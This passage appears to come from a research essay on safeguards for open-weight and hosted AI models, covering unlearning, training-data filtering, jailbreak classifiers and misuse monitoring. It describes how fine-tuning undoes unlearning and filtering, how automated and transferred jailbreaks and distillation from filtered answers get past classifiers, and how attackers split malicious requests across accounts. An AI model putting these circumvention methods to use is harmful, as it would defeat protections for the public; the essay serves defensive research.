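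Better open models therefore do little to erode refusal training itself. At every size tested, it does very little to stop people who are willing to modify a model or download a modified copy, so it has little protection left to lose. For people who use a model as released, refusal can even improve with size, as it did in the Qwen family. The danger grows because the same cheap removal gives people access to increasingly knowledgeable models.

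## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model whose weights are public?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so developers have also tried to get rid of the knowledge itself, either by removing it from a finished model (unlearning) or by leaving the material out of the training data (data filtering). Unlearning fails almost as quickly as refusal training. Filtering lasts much longer, and it sets larger models back further on the filtered subject. But in the models tested so far, someone with suitable training data could restore most of the knowledge for about $200 of computing or less.

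### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

A widely tested unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains the finished model a little further to change its internal signals. The training pushes these signals towards a random pattern when the model processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps them as they were for other text. Circuit breaking, a similar method, turns the signals away from their original direction. Afterwards the model fails quizzes on the subject, as if the knowledge had been removed.

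Most of the knowledge remains in the model after this kind of training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that describes the training as a "wrapper" around abilities that survive it. As with refusal training, a small further change to the weights can undo its effect.

In one experiment, researchers took models treated with circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The treatment soon stopped working, and the models could again answer questions about dangerous biology. The Wikipedia text can't have taught them the answers, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights after the treatment.

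The speed of recovery supports the same conclusion. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) retrained models on medical papers. A model that had unlearned medicine through RMU got better at predicting medical text almost immediately, while models that had seen little medical text during their original training improved gradually. Casper (2025) said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred, and that curating the training data improves on this about tenfold.

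### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in what the researchers had left out of the training text.

The filter had two stages. First, a program checked every document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific papers on risky biology. About 92% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. Any document with two or more terms from the list went on to a classifier, a small language model trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that failed the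 first check, which must have removed a good deal of harmless science. The resulting models still did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge of dangerous biology with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original quiz, far above chance, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple choice, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did.

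The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 papers. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back any dangerous knowledge. The comparison left out TAR, partly because applying it takes a lot of compute.

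O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training it takes to recover what filtering removed. On either reading the barrier is modest. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

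They expect good training data to be harder to get. Building the WMDP quizzes and text collections cost more than $200,000, even though they contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. The dangerous material itself would probably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker needs.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model lacking certain information will not necessarily be slow to recover it. They base this on short training runs on the Deep Ignorance models, in which the advantage of filtering could disappear depending on how the same model was represented mathematically.

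### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone puts that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking blocked this because it disrupts how the model processes such text, whatever its source. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the widest range of attacks, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

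O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can find dozens of papers, notice which ones contradict each other and turn them into a plan. More capable open models will probably do this better, and agents can do the searching themselves. So the protection from filtering can erode as models improve, even if nobody changes the weights.

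Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular set of facts. If they are right, filtering suits biology better than hacking, since much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill that developers want their models to have.

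Teaching a model false facts didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then trained the filtered models on the results. This often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology, perhaps because even wrong biology made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents from the training data is crude. An article about growing vegetables without soil may contain one sentence on salmonella. Removing the article loses the gardening information, while keeping it leaves the medical sentence in the data. A model can learn from many such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English documents, learned some basic French from stray French phrases in them.

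Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models small enough to train repeatedly can't do anything truly dangerous. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the stronger version, a blank placeholder replaced each marked token. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

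In the largest model, the placeholder method left medical ability at the level of an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents left it at the level of one trained with about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered 1.8B models scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, and one of them described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Filtering also slightly reduced ability in general biology.

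The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learned from the filtered data, not how much more work it takes to put medicine back. To measure that work, Rathi and Radford ran a separate test in which they fine-tuned models of different sizes on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger models needed less retraining as a share of the computation spent on pretraining, whichever safeguard they had.

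Unlearning weakened fastest as models grew. At 1.8B parameters, undoing the placeholder method took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore grows with size, even as the effort of undoing either one shrinks relative to the effort of training the model. The effort of undoing them may still grow in absolute terms, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so a model ten times larger took about a hundred times the computation.

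### Models of DNA and proteins

Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for biological models. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and developers typically publish their weights. Evo 2, which has up to 40B parameters, learned from the DNA of more than 128,000 species, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. In September 2025, researchers used Evo 2 to design a virus that infects bacteria and then made a working copy in the laboratory.

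Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested how well such filtering works as models grow. They trained protein models with 8M to 3B parameters, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more as the models grew and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

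Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79. Most of the sequences are public, so a lack of data is less of an obstacle here than it may be for an attacker using a language model. These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that relates to an ability to cause harm.

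An attacker may not need the exact data that the developers removed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that researchers fine-tuned the 7B version of Evo 2 on viruses related to one species, but not on that species. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted ordinary DNA from its original training data. At $4 an hour per chip, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, those 50 steps would cost about $3.

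Models generalized less well between more distant relatives. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viruses, performance fell mostly on the families they had removed, so the model couldn't compensate with what it had learned from the other families. This is compatible with the Evo 2 result, because that test used species from the same genus, which are much more closely related than viruses from different families. Restricting data on one species would therefore achieve little. It might help more to restrict data on a whole family, but only for sequences that are not yet public.

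### What a lasting barrier would have to cost

A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it keeps attackers out while others prepare. The 2026 essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates how much such a safeguard would have to cost to circumvent. It starts from a circumvention cost of about $200 for the Deep Ignorance models and assumes the safeguard should keep out someone with $10,000 for three years.

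The essay uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year hardware provides 1.4 times as much computing for the money and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these reduce costs 4.2-fold a year, or 74-fold in three years. For the safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break after three years, breaking it would have to cost about $740,000 today, about 3,700 times as much as it does for Deep Ignorance.

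Larger models could close part of this gap, since they cost more to retrain. The essay describes the relationship with a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

C is the circumvention cost of a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, here $200 at 7B. The exponent k determines how quickly cost rises with size. A model ten times larger costs ten times as much to retrain if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2. A 70B model is ten times larger than the 7B model, so 10ᵏ would have to equal about 3,700, which makes k about 3.6. The table gives the results for other assumptions, including sixfold algorithmic progress a year in the last row.

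| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today | k needed at 70B | k needed at 700B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | $27,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 4.2-fold | $740,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 8.4-fold | $5.9 million | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The starting figure may be too high. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four attacks and estimate that one attack costs about $50. A rough calculation supports them. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one attack needs some 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about ten hours on one chip. Starting from $50, the middle row of the table would require a k of 4.2 at 70B and 2.1 at 700B.

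On the other hand, a 4.2-fold yearly fall is probably too fast for the cost of retraining one particular model, and the hardware-only row is likely to be closer. Algorithmic progress mainly lets developers train a new model to the same level with less computation, but someone undoing a filter starts with an existing model, whose size doesn't change. Better fine-tuning methods could still save money, though Epoch's estimate does not measure them.

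A computing bill at the $10,000 threshold may not deter people who can pay for the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, by the essay's own account. But gathering the data for retraining could cost far more than the computing, at least for a language model. Attackers also need the skill to run the training, though according to the essay this obstacle will probably shrink as AI agents learn to do such work.

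### Whether larger models cost more to retrain

The essay treats k as unknown but probably low. Larger models learn more from each example and may be able to infer missing knowledge from related subjects, both of which would make retraining easier. But a larger filtered model also has to improve more to match its unfiltered counterpart, because that model has become more capable too.

Two studies from autumn 2026 make it possible to estimate k. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with 113M to 1.03B parameters and again used medicine as the stand-in. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. After document filtering, the smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens and the largest about 100,000, roughly the length of a novel. The Deep Ignorance attack used far more, 305 million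 tokens, probably in part because answering expert questions is harder than predicting medical text.

The number of tokens barely changed, but each token takes more computation in a larger model. Multiplying tokens by parameters gives the growth in computation for the first four rows below. The last row uses the computation that Maiwald and colleagues report for their protein models.

| Safeguard | Growth in size | Growth in retraining cost | Implied k |
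|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (medicine) | 9-fold | 7-fold | 0.9 |
| Document filtering plus RMU | 9-fold | 8-fold | 0.9 |
| Token filtering | 9-fold | 13-fold | 1.2 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | 9-fold | 49-fold | 1.8 |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 20-fold | 32- to 83-fold | 1.2 to 1.5 |

These values are rough because Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for token filtering and suppression at the largest size, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. The growth also seems to slow in the protein models, where the implied k for the same recovery is only 0.7 to 1.2 between 650M and 3B parameters.

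Plain filtering falls well short of what a 70B model would need. With a k of 1.3, undoing it would cost about $4,000 at 70B, which is below the threshold from the first day. At 700B it would cost about $80,000. Three years of cheaper hardware would lower that to $29,000, but at the essay's faster rate it would fall to $1,100. For the very largest open models, filtering might therefore hold for a few years against someone with $10,000. This projection goes far beyond the evidence, since the largest model in any of these retraining tests had 6.9B parameters.

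Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, which appears to contradict Rathi and Radford's results. Much of the disagreement arises because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which increased the total against which they measured retraining. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, the larger models learned faster at each step but started so much further behind that they needed more tokens overall, although the team had expected them to need fewer.

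There is better evidence that filtering limits a model's knowledge more as the model grows. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered language models from 50M to 5B parameters. As the models grew, the gap between them widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others, as in the studies of medicine and viral proteins.

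Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in the prompt. No filter catches every sample, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added a small number of labelling errors. Removing more text than necessary helps to compensate, but it somewhat impairs everything else the model learns. As models improve, developers may also find it harder to build a classifier that recognises everything a model could learn from.

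### Going beyond filtering

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, suppression, gives the highest k in the table. With filtering alone, the model's behaviour on the missing subject depends on whatever else it learns. Suppression also uses some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step that adjusts the weights so that the model predicts medical text worse. This kind of training tends to damage general ability when applied to a finished model, but it did little harm outside medicine and biology when spread across pretraining.

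At 1.03B parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up in predicting medical papers, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. If the same advantage held at 7B, the starting cost in the essay's formula would be $4,000 instead of $200. A 700B model would then meet the $740,000 target with a k of only 1.1, which is within the range measured so far.

That reading is hopeful, and it rests on a result from small models. In a longer attack, the suppressed model had lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions by the end, although it still did worse than the model with document filtering alone. Even the 2.1 million tokens are very little training compared with the Deep Ignorance attack. Suppression looks like the most promising addition to filtering, but researchers need to test it on models at least as large as those of O'Brien and colleagues before anyone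 relies on it.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from everybody, including vaccine researchers, which gives developers a reason not to do it. Roland and colleagues address this drawback by adding a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Training on text about that subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Removing the module after training leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. It resisted retraining about as well as a filtered model and much better than one that had undergone unlearning, though the test used only about half a million tokens. From a single training run, a developer could in principle publish the model without the modules and host the complete version on its own machines for vetted users.

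### The ceiling set by training from scratch

An attacker never has to spend more on defeating a safeguard in a model's weights than it would cost to get the same capability without those weights. If undoing a filter costs more than training an equivalent model from scratch, an attacker will train the model instead. The true limit is probably lower, because much of a model's original training has nothing to do with the dangerous subject and an attacker could skip it.

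This ceiling falls as computing gets cheaper, and here the full gain from better algorithms applies too. By the essay's estimate, Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, an equivalent model will cost less than $100,000 after a little over three years and less than $10,000 after just under five. The essay's own figures are about four and six years, which is slower than its rate implies. With hardware gains alone, it would take almost 14 years to get below $100,000. Even a perfect filter on a model like Evo 2 may therefore be a barrier for only a few years.

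For the largest language models, the ceiling set by the cost of training from scratch is too high to matter soon. Even if costs fall at the essay's faster rate, a model that costs $300 million to train today would still cost about $4 million in three years. Retraining the published model to undo any safeguard tested so far will remain much cheaper.

An attacker could also download a capable model that nobody filtered, which is cheaper than either. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content from their training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. The essay points out that nothing compels every developer to adopt such a safeguard, and that a single developer who declines can defeat its purpose. If an attacker must spend $80,000 to retrain a 700B model that lacks dangerous biology, that cost protects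 the public only until another developer releases an unfiltered model of similar ability.

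## Do filters on hosted models hold when attackers have strong open models?

Filters on hosted models have become harder to beat and much cheaper to run since early 2025. Stronger open models help attackers look for ways past these filters, but the filters are improving too. If open models stay about as far behind hosted ones as they are now, the newest hosted models will probably remain about as hard to jailbreak. The larger loss is in coverage, because once open models gain a capability, people can use it without a filter. Open models can also learn dangerous skills from a hosted model's harmless answers, which contain little for a filter to detect.

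### How the filters work

Two classifiers typically guard a hosted model. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Both are separate from the model, so they can still block an exchange when a jailbreak gets past the model's own refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds filters for its models. Staff write a list of rules, the "constitution", which permits some subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbids others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic adds translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks, then trains another language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

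After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers.

All of this happens on the provider's machines, so neither classifier sees the requests of someone who runs the weights alone.

### Thousands of hours of attack

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's main concern was universal jailbreaks, single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to a would-be weapon maker, who needs help with many steps.

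Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No submitted jailbreak got answers to all ten. When answers had to be as detailed as those from a model without safeguards, the most successful participant got six, using several jailbreaks.

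A filter can make a complex task hard to complete even if attackers get a full answer six times out of ten, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a task had ten independent steps and each needed a full answer, a 60% chance at each step would give a 0.6% chance of completing all ten. This exaggerates the protection, because real attackers can fill some gaps from other sources.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically on jailbreaks left out of its training. It blocked 95% of them, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. No paid attackers tried to break this version, so the thousands of hours of attack tested only the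 prototype.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later classifiers. An "exchange classifier" judges each part of an answer together with the request, which exposes harmful answers that look innocent on their own. It was more robust than the earlier design but needed 50% more computation, so a lighter check was added before it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula that reads signals the model already computes while writing. The probe examines all traffic with almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% to a full classifier. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses a little more computation but doesn't stop the user from getting an answer.

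The table compares four systems that people were paid to attack. A serious flaw is a jailbreak that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Each system's cost is shown relative to that of the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
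| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing of the single exchange classifier, so a provider has little financial reason to go without a filter. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, which wasn't universal. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 flaws on average, but even if the final system were no more robust, there would be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the payments also changed between some of the tests.

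According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Such contests therefore test a filter only against the people who enter them.

### Fable 5 and the cost of a wider margin

The most public test of a filter in 2026 began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards shortly after launch, which Anthropic denied. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July.

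Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the repair, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

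The 99% applies to one known technique, so it isn't comparable with the 95% that Sharma and colleagues measured on unfamiliar ones. The episode does show that a provider can repair a hosted model for every user at once, within weeks. But Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and to close the gap it made them block even more. If attackers keep improving, a provider can hold its block rate steady this way for some time, but many of the harmless requests it blocks will come from legitimate security researchers.

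Better models can also improve detection. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge each conversation right after it answers. On Fable 5, this flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had found, and 78% of all the potentially harmful ones, at a 1% false positive rate. The method improves with the model because the same model answers and assesses. But it only flags conversations for review. If it were used to block them, it would refuse 1% of harmless conversations, about twenty times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest filter.

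### Attack success and the capability gap

An attacker can use an open model to write jailbreaks automatically. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much the quality of that model matters. They removed the refusals from 22 open models and had them attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. The attackers could send requests and read the answers but had no access to the target's weights.

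More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. Success depended mainly on the gap between the two, which Panfilov and colleagues measured with scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each percentage to a logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the middle line across the targets is:

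logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. The next table applies the formula to hypothetical scores. The closed model rises from 85% to 90% and the open model from 80% to 86.4%, which keeps the gap between them constant in log-odds.

| Attacker | Target | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Old open model, 80% | Old closed model, 85% | 20% |
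| New open model, 86.4% | New closed model, 90% | 20% |
| Old open model, 80% | New closed model, 90% | 10% |
| New open model, 86.4% | Old closed model, 85% | 36% |

If open models stay a constant number of months behind closed ones and both improve at a steady pace on the logit scale, attacks on the newest closed model succeed as often as before. If progress speeds up, the same lag covers a wider gap, so attacks succeed less often. They succeed more often if the lag shrinks.

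In the last row, an old hosted model becomes easier to break when a better open model comes out. Attackers then have little reason to break it, because their own model is more capable. This apparent erosion therefore matters mainly when the hosted system has access to something else they want, such as a company's files.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than the line predicts, probably because Meta had trained them more heavily for safety, so a developer's effort matters as well as capability. All these attacks were on models protected only by their own refusals, with no separate classifier. Nobody has published a similar curve for a filter like Anthropic's. The 95% and 14% block rates that Sharma and colleagues measured suggest that a filter would greatly lower the whole curve, but they don't show whether the curve would still rise as attackers improve.

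Attackers can also practise on open models in private. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading closed ones. This transfer is a reason to expect attackers to have some advantage beyond what the capability gap predicts, though the podcast's published summary gives no success rates.

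### Attack and defence with more computing

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied computing power rather than capability. They mostly tested classifiers, so their results are relevant to filters, although the tasks were simple, such as recognising spam. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The defender repeatedly attacked its own classifier and trained it on the inputs that had fooled it. This worked well at first. On the spam task, extra training that used 0.001% as much computation as the original training cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

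However, for a classifier of any given size, when the defender doubled its computing, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. As an invented example, if each doubling by the defender required 0.8 of a doubling by the attacker, then after ten doublings the defender would use 1,024 times as much computing and the attacker would need only 256 times as much. An attacker whose computing also grew 1,024-fold would have four times what it needed.

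A constant lag therefore does not guarantee a stable result in this setting. If attackers' computing grows as fast as the provider's but stays some months behind, they eventually make up for the delay. Larger classifiers could change this. Howe and colleagues found that attacking larger trained classifiers took more computing relative to defending them, and they conclude that defenders could gain the advantage if this trend continues. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers of five sizes and also found that larger ones blocked more attacks. A provider that enlarges its filter as its models grow may keep attackers from gaining on it, but one that only retrains the same small filter will probably block fewer attacks over time.

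A hosted filter is safer than Howe and colleagues' experiments suggest, because their strongest attack had full access to the classifier's weights, which outsiders lack, and because a provider can close the account of someone who keeps triggering the filter. However, no classifier of any size reliably withstood an attack very different from those in its training, though larger ones coped with slightly different attacks. Strong open models could make new kinds of attack easier to find, which is a more serious threat than repeating old ones faster.

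### What open models learn from harmless answers

An attacker doesn't have to get a harmful answer past the filter. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, had ordinary access to hosted models and full control of open models whose refusals other people had removed. They fine-tuned the open models on harmless-looking answers from the hosted ones and then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The result is the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

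share recovered = (score after training − score before) / (hosted model's score − score before)

If an open model scored 20 before training and 36 after, and the hosted model scored 60, training would have closed 16 of the 40 points between them, or 40% of the gap. In the main results, the hosted model's score was that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its refusals.

| Open model | Source of the answers | Share recovered |
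|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

The same open model gained far more from a stronger teacher, and its gain rose with each new release from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The 71.1% figure is still relative to the gap with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Llama remained further behind Opus itself. Stronger open models also tended to gain more, though the pattern was less regular. On a cruder measure that counts technical keywords, a 27B model gained the least. Training the open models on textbooks or on their own answers gave little or no improvement, so the benefit came from the hosted model.

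Anthropic's 2025 classifiers made no measurable difference. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 49.0% of the gap using answers from a model guarded by the classifiers and 47.2% using answers from an unguarded model. The classifiers were strict, refusing 99.92% of the first set of harmless chemistry questions. Blocking harmful answers still had some value. In a separate comparison, training on harmless answers recovered 33.7% of the gap, about a third less than the 50.9% recovered by training on openly harmful ones.

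These scores don't show that anyone could make a weapon. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with chemical weapons experts on 88% of the pairs of answers they compared. But it caught only about half of the errors the researchers had planted in good answers, and a single error can ruin a chemical procedure.

Even so, the study shows a limit of filters that block rates don't measure. People can use each new closed model to transfer part of its ability to existing open models, which shortens the lag for that ability before any developer releases a new open model. Even if open models trail by a constant number of months overall, they may trail by less in subjects where someone has done this. Competitors do something similar for general ability when they train on closed models' answers at large scale. A filter can't stop either practice without refusing much ordinary science,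 so Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers vet customers before giving them access to advanced scientific abilities.

### A high block rate on a shrinking share of misuse

The Fable 5 episode also illustrates the difference between a block rate and coverage. Anthropic gave the task from the Amazon report to other models, and several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also show how to exploit the flaw in question. Blocking the technique in more than 99% of cases therefore withheld very little from an attacker willing to use another model.

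Anthropic's rules follow this reasoning. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Once other models can find a given kind of flaw, Anthropic would prefer to let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks similarly measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been rated severe in December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

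That is a sensible way to run a filter, and it means the provider stops blocking capabilities that have spread to open models. The block rate can stay at 95% or 99% even as this happens, because testers measure it only on what the filter is still meant to block. But if a provider stopped releasing better models, then at the current lag between hosted and open models, within about a year its filter would no longer fully cover any capability.

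It is hard to tell from records of misuse how far attackers have switched to open models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse reported in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved Fable or the similarly capable Mythos models. The filters may have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period the report covers, and Anthropic would not have seen anyone who used an open model instead.

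## What can providers still see when capable models run on private machines?

A company that hosts a model can log what its users ask and link requests that look harmless individually. It can't see how people use a model on their own machines. Better models make monitoring more accurate, but monitoring covers a shrinking share of misuse as open models become able to do tasks that once required a hosted model. Cloud companies and download platforms can see some use of open models, though usually much less than a closed model's developer can.

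### How providers watch their users

A filter decides within seconds whether to block an answer, while monitoring can take days or weeks. The provider keeps logs of requests and answers, and software searches them for suspicious patterns within one account or across several that seem linked. At Anthropic, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use their findings to improve the filters, and share some of those findings with governments, other companies and the public.

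In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes an Iranian spyware developer who spread the work across free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the developer broke the work into small web-programming jobs, each harmless on its own. Anthropic linked the accounts and banned them.

A group in northern Yemen similarly split its work on guidance software for rockets and missiles across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic banned these accounts too, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

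Monitoring can also expose much more than the requests that prompted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel. The think tank's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, which came from Russia.

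These reports show that monitoring catches serious misuse, but not how much it misses, since companies can only describe the cases they found. Some discoveries also depend on outside help, as when Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative group.

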